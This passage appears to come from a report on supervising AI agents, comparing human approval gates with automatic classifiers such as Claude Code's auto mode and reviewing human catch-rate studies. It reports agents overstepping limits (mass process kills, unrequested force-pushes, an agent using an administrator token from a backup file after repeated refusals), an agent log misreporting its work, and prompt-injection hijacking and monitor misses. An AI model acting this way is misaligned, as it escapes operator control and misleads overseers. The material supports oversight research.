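If errors don't spread (β = 0), the cheapest policy is to review every action when the expected harm per action, h, exceeds the review cost, c, and none when it is smaller. If errors do spread, reviewing only some actions can be best. In the paper's example, people should review about a fifth of an agent's actions when the expected harm per action is a third of the review cost, and almost all of them when it is 80% of that cost.

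The model assumes that review removes all harm and that every action is equally risky, so its numbers are not a guide for real systems. But it does show why occasionally reviewing low-stakes actions can be worthwhile. For example, a wrong payee record can cause many later payments to go to the wrong account.

Agents can also save people's attention by asking fewer questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers an agent that lacks a piece of information and can either search for it or ask a person. In its worked example, the agent asks immediately if the penalty for submitting a question is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. This approach suits questions such as which file format a customer wants, but not payment approvals, where the agent should not decide when to ask.

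IMDA recommends tracking how often approvers reject or change an agent's actions, and how quickly they respond, to find out whether they are still paying attention. A low rejection rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, but it may also mean that the agent makes few mistakes. If 1% of 400 monthly requests are wrong, a perfect approver rejects four and one who catches half of the errors rejects two, a difference that chance alone could produce. Extreme response times are easier to interpret because, for example, nobody can check a contract in three seconds.

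### What deployed agents do

Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls made by agents that customers had built on its models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

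The 73% is an estimate of human involvement, not an approval rate, and a person could count as involved without having approved the particular action. Anthropic had its model Claude classify the calls, and treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because manual checks found that Claude had sometimes marked human involvement where there was none.

The 0.8% figure supports a threshold, because gates on irreversible actions alone would stop about one call in 125. However, nearly half of the sample was software engineering, and code is often easy to restore. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is emailing a customer, which a support agent may do many times a day.

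People appeared to have some part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. In later usage data on coding, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A gate on the plan fits the way these users work better than a gate on every command, but it would not catch a destructive command that the plan never mentioned.

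Anthropic concludes that requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". But Anthropic sells the agents that this requirement would slow down, and its study measured how people use agents, not how much harm different approval arrangements prevent.

Survey evidence from 2025 shows companies limiting agents' autonomy more tightly. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people working on 86 agents that were in use or on trial. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. Of the 31 who answered a question about evaluation, 74% relied on people to check results.

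Many survey respondents came through the researchers' own networks and events, and "intervention" covers more than approval. The survey also ended in October 2025, and agents have since worked for longer without a pause. In Claude Code, the longest uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes that month to over 45 in January 2026.

Some agents described in the interviews can only read data, so an engineer carries out whatever they recommend. Agents that deal with outsiders have tighter restrictions, including mandatory approval at critical steps. Teams that use a model to score an agent's answers send the low-scoring ones to experts and have people check a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Without that sample, they would learn little about mistakes in the answers that skip expert review.

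## The case for automatic checks and review afterwards

Some engineers would remove most approvals of individual actions, including many that would remain under a risk threshold. They would instead limit what an agent can access, use automatic checks to allow or block actions, make mistakes quick to reverse, and have people review the results.

In software, this position is older than AI agents. In their 2010 book *Continuous Delivery*, Jez Humble and David Farley argued for releasing code in small, frequent steps through an automated series of tests. Suppose a change advisory board, a committee outside the development team that approves changes to live systems, meets once a week. Forty changes might then go live together. If the release fails, engineers have to work out which change caused the fault, and undoing the release also withdraws the 39 that worked. A team that releases each change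 as soon as it passes its tests knows which one to withdraw. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, has also found in its surveys that outside approval is associated with slower releases.

Anthropic takes a similar position on coding agents. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and argues that people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. Most of the requests were probably harmless, and if so, few of them needed a person's approval.

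### Limits on what an agent can reach

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Automatic checks make failures less likely, and limits on access reduce the damage even when a check misses something.

The simplest limit is a restricted credential, a password or key that permits only some actions. An agent that investigates late orders can have a database login that lets it read orders but not change them. A payments agent can have a key that lets it prepare transfers but not release them. If keys expire after an hour, a thief can use a stolen one for an hour at most.

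A company can also run the agent in an isolated environment, or sandbox, from which it can reach only certain files and network addresses. Anthropic argues that file and network limits are both necessary. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out secret files, and without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and regain network access. Commands inside the sandbox can run without permission prompts because they can do little damage.

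Keeping credentials out of the sandbox prevents anyone from stealing them from it, as Anthropic points out in a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). A separate program can hold the key and attach it to permitted requests, although a hijacked agent could still misuse those requests.

Stray credentials are a danger. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes a small test of coding agents in which one agent tried to use an administrator's command to purge a calendar. An automatic check refused it seven times. The agent reported that it had tried every credential it had, including an administrator's token from a backup file. Across the test, the check refused requests in 5 of 90 steps, while agents working without it did something forbidden in 4 of 60 runs. These numbers are too small to measure how much the check helped, and the paper draws no statistical conclusion.

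Spending caps make it harder to avoid a gate by splitting a payment, and they limit the loss between reviews. If an agent's payment card allows $500 a day and someone reads the statement every third day, the company can lose at most $1,500 before anyone looks. A cap on messages per hour limits how many customers a faulty agent can mislead.

Tight limits also make an agent less useful, and companies are under pressure to loosen them. Anthropic said in May 2026 that it now routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. The company believes that failures have become less likely, but the damage from one could now be greater, so automatic checks and fast reversal matter more.

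### Tests, staged release and delayed sending

Automated tests run new code on known cases and compare the results with the correct ones. They can run on every change, but they find only the kinds of fault that someone anticipated. An agent that writes both the code and its tests can build the same misunderstanding into both.

Staged release limits the harm from faults that the tests miss. Suppose a shop handles 6,000 checkouts an hour and a new version breaks 20% of them. If every customer gets the new version and staff take half an hour to notice and restore the old one, 600 checkouts fail. If only 5% of customers get it and software restores the old version after ten minutes, ten fail.

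Smaller faults take longer to find. If 1% of checkouts normally fail and the new version breaks another 0.5%, the customers who have it will see four or five failures an hour instead of three. It could take most of a working day to tell that difference from chance. A fault that charges the wrong price may not produce an error message. Restoring the old code won't repair records that the new version has overwritten, so a company needs backups too.

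With delayed sending, the software holds a message or payment for a fixed time, then sends it unless someone cancels it. Gmail's undo feature, for example, holds an email for up to 30 seconds. Unlike with an approval gate, the action goes ahead if nobody responds. The delay helps only if someone uses the time, perhaps to reread the message or run a slower automatic check; otherwise, a ten-minute hold on replies just makes customers wait.

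### Review by sample

If people review a random share s of all actions, and k of the actions are wrong, the chance that the sample includes at least one wrong action is:

1 − (1 − s)^k

Suppose an agent sends 1,000 replies a day, 1% of them are wrong, and staff read a random 5%, or 50 a day. The chance that their sample includes at least one wrong reply is 40% on the first day and 92% by the end of the fifth, when 50 customers have received wrong answers. On average, the sample includes one in 20 of the wrong replies. If staff recognise only half of the errors they read, they find one in 40.

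Sampling is useful for estimating an error rate and finding recurring mistakes, such as a misreading of the returns policy. It is poor at catching rare disasters, because a 5% sample has a 95% chance of missing a single ruinous message. A company can reduce that risk by also reviewing every action that was unusually large or led to a complaint.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

In auto mode, software makes most of the permission decisions that Claude Code used to leave to the user. It first applies fixed rules, which let the agent search and read files without approval, with a few exceptions. The agent can also edit most files in the project folder, because the developer can inspect and undo those edits. Narrow permissions that the user granted earlier still apply, but Claude Code suspends broad ones, such as permission to run any command, because they would let dangerous commands skip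 the remaining checks.

Most other actions, including web requests and many commands, go to a classifier, which is a second AI model. The classifier first runs a fast filter that decides in one word whether to allow or block the action. Anthropic tuned this filter to block when in doubt. If the filter flags the action, the model examines the same material again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower step runs only occasionally.

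The classifier has to judge whether the user authorised the action. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of the code), and the agent tries to delete branches from the shared server. The classifier should block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the text of web pages it has read. This prevents the agent from arguing for a dangerous command and keeps planted instructions away from the classifier. A separate check scans incoming text and warns the agent of apparent hijacking attempts. However, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent found in a search from one it made up.

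When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user to decide. If no user is present, the blocked action does not run and the agent continues with other work, according to Anthropic's settings guide, *Permission modes*.

Anthropic reports that an agent at the company tried to kill processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster. It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

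### Auto mode's error rates

In March 2026, Anthropic published results for the filter alone and for the two steps together.

| Test set | Error measured | Filter alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | False rejections | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

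The second step reduces false rejections from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is about nine of the 52 overreaching actions, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The test set also leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed, because it contains only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later.

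In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the project's history. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits.

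The value of the second step depends on the cost of a missed action. If one action in 1,000 overreaches, then over 10,000 actions the second step avoids about 810 false rejections but misses about one more overreaching action than the filter alone would. The filter alone would be better only if a missed action cost more than about 800 times as much as a false rejection. A false rejection usually leads to one retry. If a retry costs ten cents, the break-even loss is about $80, which is more than most scratch files are worth but far less than a live database is worth. A company could therefore use both steps for everyday coding and still require a person's approval for changes to the database.

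Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. In Apollo Research's tests with artificial attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after the changes. Apollo is a British AI safety company. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether planted instructions could hijack the agent. None of the 720 attempts succeeded with auto mode on, but only 0.09% succeeded against the same generation of models without it, so the models' own resistance explains nearly all of that result. In Anthropic's experiment with human reviewers, the reviewers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%.

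### Rollout to individuals and enterprises

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a research preview of auto mode on 24 March. At that stage, Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments. Auto mode became available to all users on 10 July and became the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans on 14 August, as Hall reported in *PSA* (2026). Enterprise customers had to opt in at first.

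That changed on 28 September, when auto mode became the default on every plan, including Enterprise, according to release notes from Anthropic (2026). The change covers interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which its publisher last checked against the software on 12 November, also lists auto mode as the default on every plan.

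Exceptions include organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, and automated runs with no user present. Both start in Manual mode, in which Claude Code asks before most actions. In automated runs, it refuses any action that needs approval and doesn't have it. Administrators can choose a different default or turn auto mode off. Anthropic's other apps are on a separate schedule. In October, the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most of them on Pro, Max and Team plans, and promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their default.

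### Actions that still wait for a person

Even in auto mode, Claude Code blocks some consequential steps by default, including releasing code to live systems, changing the structure of a live database, and merging a pull request that no person has approved. The agent also can't approve its own pull request.

A user can lift many of these blocks by naming the exact action. Telling the agent "you can force-push" is too vague, but an instruction to force-push a particular branch can be enough. This form of advance approval does not provide segregation of duties, because the person giving permission is usually the one who assigned the work.

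A company that wants stricter controls can write its own rules. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains how to require a person's approval for chosen commands, such as opening a pull request, while the agent does everything else automatically. Another type of rule bans a command even if the user or classifier would allow it. Telling the agent "don't push until I review" is less reliable, because Claude Code shortens long conversations and may drop the instruction. Developers can also add personal exceptions that override some of the company's weaker rules, so a ban that must hold belongs in managed settings, as an essential hook does.

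Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". When it made auto mode the default in August, it still advised users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Some of Anthropic's customers use auto mode but still review certain actions themselves. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed staff at three of these companies for Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three pull requests ready for review in the morning. The engineer switches auto mode off when the agent comments on a colleague's code, and reads each comment before it is posted. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks every action by hand when working on live infrastructure. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company,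 a manager set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people.

Anthropic chose these customers, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that auto mode is safe. The exceptions they make are more informative, because people who are enthusiastic about automatic checks for code still want to approve messages and changes to live systems, where a mistake can affect others before anyone corrects it.

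### When fixing mistakes afterwards is enough

Review afterwards depends on someone noticing a wrong action quickly and being able to undo it. The loss from one wrong action can be written as:

L = h × t + u + R

Here h is the harm per hour while the mistake continues, t is the hours until someone stops it, u is the cost of undoing it, and R is the permanent loss. Staged release reduces h, monitoring reduces t, and backups reduce u and R.

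Suppose a checkout fault would cost a shop $6,000 an hour if every customer had the new version. If only 5% of customers have it, the fault costs $300 an hour. If software restores the old version after ten minutes and an engineer spends $20 worth of time confirming the repair, the total loss is $70, so a gate would save little. But if an agent sends $250,000 to a forger's account by a final transfer, almost the whole loss is R from the start, and faster detection may recover nothing.

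Payments and customer messages each include some steps that meet the condition and some that don't.

| Step | Will someone notice in time? | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recording an invoice in the wrong account | Usually, when staff check the books | Yes |
| Scheduling a payment for next week | Yes, if someone checks the schedule | Yes, until the payment goes out |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | Only if someone confirms them with the supplier | Yes, until the next payment |
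| Making a final transfer | Perhaps not until the real supplier complains | Only if the recipient returns the money |
| Drafting a reply | Yes, if someone or something checks it before sending | Yes |
| Sending wrong advice | Perhaps not until the customer acts on it | Partly, with a correction or compensation |
| Sending one customer's data to another | Only if someone reports it | No |

Most of the preparation can therefore run on automatic checks, and the difficult steps are mainly those where money or information leaves the company. A change of bank details is an exception, because the company can easily reverse it but may not discover that it was fraudulent until after the next payment. Delayed sending can give a company time to act on a warning, but only if the warning comes before the delay ends.

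Even an irreversible action doesn't always need a gate if the loss is small. A company that sends hundreds of $40 refunds a day can cap the daily total, review a sample of the refunds afterwards and accept the remaining losses. It has less right to accept the loss when a customer relies on wrong advice, because the customer bears it.

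## Do human approvers catch errors?

The case for requiring human approval of every consequential action depends on approvers noticing the wrong ones. Supporters of automatic checks think people mostly approve actions without checking them. Researchers have tested this by planting wrong actions among ordinary ones and measuring the share that approvers stop. This catch rate ranges from about one in seven to three in four.

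### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

The largest experiment, which Anthropic published in August 2026, had the lowest catch rate. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in an environment built for the study and answered its permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

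The testers refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including nearly all of those that the testers refused:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Willison points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past auto mode. Adding the testers as a second check would barely have helped, because they caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Blocking every command that either auto mode or the testers refused would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

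Testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue, the decline in an approver's attention as requests pile up, would produce this drop, but it may not be the whole explanation, because the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue also can't account for most of the misses, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

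The sample was large enough that the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points. A bigger uncertainty is whether the testers behaved as they would at work. They did not own the code and had no live database to lose, and some may have reasonably assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Developers whose own projects are at risk have more reason to read the prompt, but they also answer prompts for months rather than for one session, which may make them less attentive.

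Anthropic also sells the product that came out ahead, and it reports results from this experiment only for the dangerous commands. A tester who refused every request would have scored 100%, so a fair comparison also requires knowing how many harmless commands each side stopped. Auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's earlier tests, but there is no matching figure for the testers.

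The experiment is good evidence that people busy with something else can approve an obviously dangerous command, but much weaker evidence about whether a finance manager whose job that afternoon is to release six payments would approve a bad one.

### Prompts and plans

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in its earlier figures. Neither rate shows whether people are paying attention. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect approver would approve 99.9% of requests, and someone who never read them would approve 100%. Users who approve 97% refuse 30 requests in every 1,000, but the dangerous one may still not be among them.

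Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A developer usually knows whether a plan matches what they wanted, but may not know what a long command will do. Developers also see the plan before the work starts, when it is easier to change direction. This suggests that companies should ask approvers fewer, broader questions. If a task involves 40 commands, approvers may give more thought to one question about the plan and another about the release than to 40 questions about commands.

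The comparison doesn't prove that approvers catch more errors when they are asked larger questions. Users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they have found a mistake, and plans probably need changing more often than commands do. Nobody planted dangerous plans to see how many users would refuse them. A direct test would involve hiding the same error in a plan and in a series of commands, then counting how often users catch it in each.

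Frequent prompts also lead people to switch them off. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had turned on the mode that bypasses permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

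Users' past approvals are a poor guide to what they want. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They warn toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just be tired. If a tool turned ten quick approvals into a standing permission, later actions could go through unreviewed because the user was inattentive one afternoon.

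### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. An AI model scored each session on how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Deleting rows from a live database, for example, scored 7 out of 10 for harm. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm scoring 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those under auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

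Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved real projects. But users chose their own mode instead of being assigned one at random, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because they were working on live systems, where a mistake does more damage. In that case, their sessions would contain more serious harm even if manual approval worked better.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 2,625 of the auto mode ones. Each flagged group would contain 63 sessions with serious unrequested harm, and the two modes would be equally safe. Anthropic does not report how often sessions in each mode were flagged. Another bias works against auto mode, which lets an agent work for longer without stopping, so one session may contain more actions that could go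 wrong. The comparison gives the experiment some support, but it can't show that auto mode caused the lower rate.

### Physicians and AI-drafted replies

Doctors are approvers with long training and a professional duty to check. Many US hospitals let patients write to their doctors online, and some now use AI to draft the replies. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area handled 18 patient messages with AI drafts. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. The physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one addressed all four, but 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

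The errors were factual inaccuracies or omissions that could harm the patient. *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that the physicians sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Since they missed the errors in about two-thirds of the faulty drafts, they must have edited between a fifth and a third of the faulty drafts without fixing the error. An edit therefore doesn't show that the approver checked the facts, because someone can soften the greeting and still overlook a wrong dose.

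The sample was small, with only twenty physicians from one hospital system, and no real patient was waiting for an answer. Still, the physicians caught only a third of the errors, even though they were qualified and the task was familiar.

In live use, clinicians seem much less willing to accept AI drafts. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks in 2023. On average, a clinician used the draft for 20% of the replies that had one. They reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion, although they spent no less time on their messages. In New York, 75 health professionals used 19.4% of drafts between October 2023 and August 2024, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025).

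Physicians at a Dutch hospital used AI drafts more often but rewrote them heavily. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) studied 919 replies by 100 physicians, who had to review every message before sending it. They started from the draft in 58% of replies but kept more than a tenth of its text in only 43% of those, or about a quarter of all replies. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians at one US site used only 2.6% of drafts unchanged or with few edits. A later review, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), found that use was low in live pilots and that drafts almost always needed editing.

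These clinicians were not rubber-stamping. But a clinician may discard a draft because it is too long or misses the point, and usage rates don't measure how many errors reached patients. The clinicians also had a different choice from someone at an approval gate. At Stanford and in the Dutch hospital, they could start with the draft or a blank reply, so ignoring the draft was easy. At a gate on a support agent's messages, the reply is already written and approving it is the quickest option, which is closer to the simulation. The drafts in these pilots also came from models now years old. If newer drafts are better, clinicians will probably use more of them and encounter errors less often.

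Human review of AI text sometimes works well. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on automated clinical notes, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were common in those notes, so reviewers had reason to expect them, and garbled words are often easy to see. O'Kane and colleagues warn that omissions are harder to find, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. An approver would face the same difficulty with a reply to a customer that leaves out an exception to the returns policy.

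### Higher catch rates when errors are common

In two 2026 experiments, approvers did far better than Anthropic's testers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overstepped.

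Participants let the assistant announce the user's trip in a public post 21% of the time, but let it call the airport to confirm a flight 88% of the time. Some approvals of the call may not have been mistakes, because a user might welcome a call they hadn't asked for. Participants blocked 68% of the unrequested actions other than the call.

The other experiment, in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), tested requests that look harmless on their own. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file and ask permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so only someone who knows where the file came from can see the problem. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, six of them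 malicious. They refused 45% of the malicious requests with an ordinary approval prompt and 76% with the most informative display.

| Experiment | Approvers | Wrong actions | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Biro and colleagues, reported by PcMED Project | 20 physicians | 4 of 18 | About 33% |
| Yan | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
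| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, best display | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

Catch rates were mostly higher where wrong actions were more common, plausibly because someone who finds a bad request every few minutes has a reason to keep looking. However, the experiments differed in many other ways, and none varied only the share of wrong actions. If the pattern is real, the rates in the lower half of the table are probably too optimistic for most workplaces, where errors are rare. For example, when one supplier payment in 1,000 is wrong, an approver may go months without seeing an error.

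### A clear account of the consequences

What approvers see can greatly affect whether they catch errors. Hossain and colleagues gave each group of 20 volunteers a different display. The first group saw a short description of the action, and the second also saw its exact details. The third saw the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth saw the same facts as the third, but with one sentence stating that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor.

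| Display | Malicious requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Combined effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The statement of combined effect may have helped further, but the study was too small to be sure. After adjustment, results were 7.9 percentage points better with the statement than with the full log, with a plausible range from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point worsening. The statement did not help volunteers catch violations that depended on a chain of several steps; they approved seven of 30 such requests with either display.

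More information also made people refuse more harmless requests, which matters when nearly all requests are harmless. If ten of every 1,000 requests are malicious, then at the rates in the table, moving from the short description to the combined effect would stop about three more malicious requests and about 58 more harmless ones. That is a good trade for changes to a supplier's bank details, where a false rejection leads to a phone call and a missed fraud costs $250,000, but a poor one for routine replies to customers.

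A clearer display can also make people too confident. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested ways of presenting a web-browsing agent's work (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). With their final design, 12 participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In an earlier round, an agent wrote in its log that it had put three items in a shopping basket when the basket held only two, and the participant believed the log.

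The summary should therefore come from a record that the agent can't write. Hossain and colleagues based their summary on a separate monitor that records what the agent does, not what it reports. The monitor detected only 89.2% of violations in testing, and an approver who relies on it won't see a consequence it missed.

An approver can't always tell what a command will do from its text, because a familiar command may run a script that someone has altered. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that first runs the command in a disposable copy of the workspace and records its effects. The approver is an AI model. When it had only the text, it blocked both dangerous commands and harmless ones with the same text. It allowed less harm and blocked fewer harmless commands when it had the recorded effects. The same information should help a human approver, but the experiment doesn't test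 that.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily noticed defects that made the automatic checks fail. When the checks passed despite a defect, they often missed it while feeling confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it. Seeing a failed test may therefore help approvers more than a reminder to be careful, although it can't help with faults that the tests don't cover.

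### Fewer requests and more time

Anthropic's figures suggest that fewer requests should help, but its experiment did not assign people to receive few or many prompts. Yan came closer to testing this by having an AI model automatically approve eight safe actions for one group, which left ten prompts instead of 18. That group still saw all seven unrequested actions and blocked 53.9% of them, no better than the 59.6% blocked by people who saw every action. However, participants spent only about two minutes answering prompts, probably too little time for fatigue to set in. A company that cuts an approver's load from 200 requests a day to 20 might see a different result.

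People in a third group wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who had to approve everything. Perhaps having written rules made the third group feel protected. A threshold that reduces the number of requests does not guarantee that people will check the remaining ones more carefully.

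Approvers need time to read, and many take very little. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each action. Hossain's volunteers took twice as long with the best display as with the ordinary prompt, but they also had more to read, so the experiment can't separate the effect of time from that of information. In a simulation that O'Kane and colleagues cite, clinicians took an average of four and a half minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that pace, an approver who did nothing else could check about 100 items in a working day. The practitioners in Salerno's study reported looking less closely under time pressure. A minimum reading time and an hourly cap on approvals are plausible remedies, but none of these researchers tested either.

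### Expertise and planted errors

Approvers need some expertise because they can't judge a command they don't understand. But expertise isn't enough, since physicians missed two-thirds of the errors in a task they do every week.

Developers who review code carefully may still approve their agents' actions without much scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running commands or reading sensitive files, without looking closely. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference that chance could easily explain. An agent can delete data while it works and leave no trace in the code, so even a thorough code review would not reveal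 the deletion.

Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to say they often approved actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who had not). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how much each developer used agents. These self-reports can't show that awareness makes people careless, but they give little reason to expect much from a training course on AI risks. Developers who inspected the exact lines an agent had changed were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files without close review.

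A company could also plant wrong requests among the real ones, as the experimenters did. This might keep approvers alert by making errors less rare, but none of these experiments tested whether it does. It is more clearly useful as a direct way to measure the catch rate, which a company needs to apply the rule for deciding whether a gate is worthwhile. As in Anthropic's experiment, the software would change only what the approver sees, so approving a planted payment would move no money.

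A company that tests approvers with planted errors would need a fair number of them. If an approver catches 10 out of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. With 50 out of 100, the range narrows to between 40% and 60%. The company should also count the correct requests that the approver refuses, because refusing everything would produce a perfect score. The planted errors have to resemble the real danger, because an approver who spots every payment with an extra zero may still approve an invoice from a forger who has copied a supplier's letterhead.

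## Does a second or third approver help?

If one approver misses at least half of the wrong actions, an obvious remedy is to add a second. How much the second approver helps depends on whether they make different mistakes from the first.

### Approvers who decide independently

Suppose each approver catches a share d of wrong actions, and a refusal from any of them stops the action. A wrong action then gets through only if everyone misses it. If the misses are independent, so that one person's miss makes a colleague's no more likely, n approvers together catch:

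1 − (1 − d)^n

If each approver independently catches half of the problems, two catch 75% and three catch 87.5%. Anthropic measured a catch rate of 13.6% in its testers. At that rate, three approvers catch 35.5%, which is still worse than one person who catches half.

False rejections also accumulate. If each approver refuses 2% of correct actions, three in series refuse 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%, of them. Out of 1,000 correct releases, three approvers would hold up about 59, compared with 20 for a single approver.

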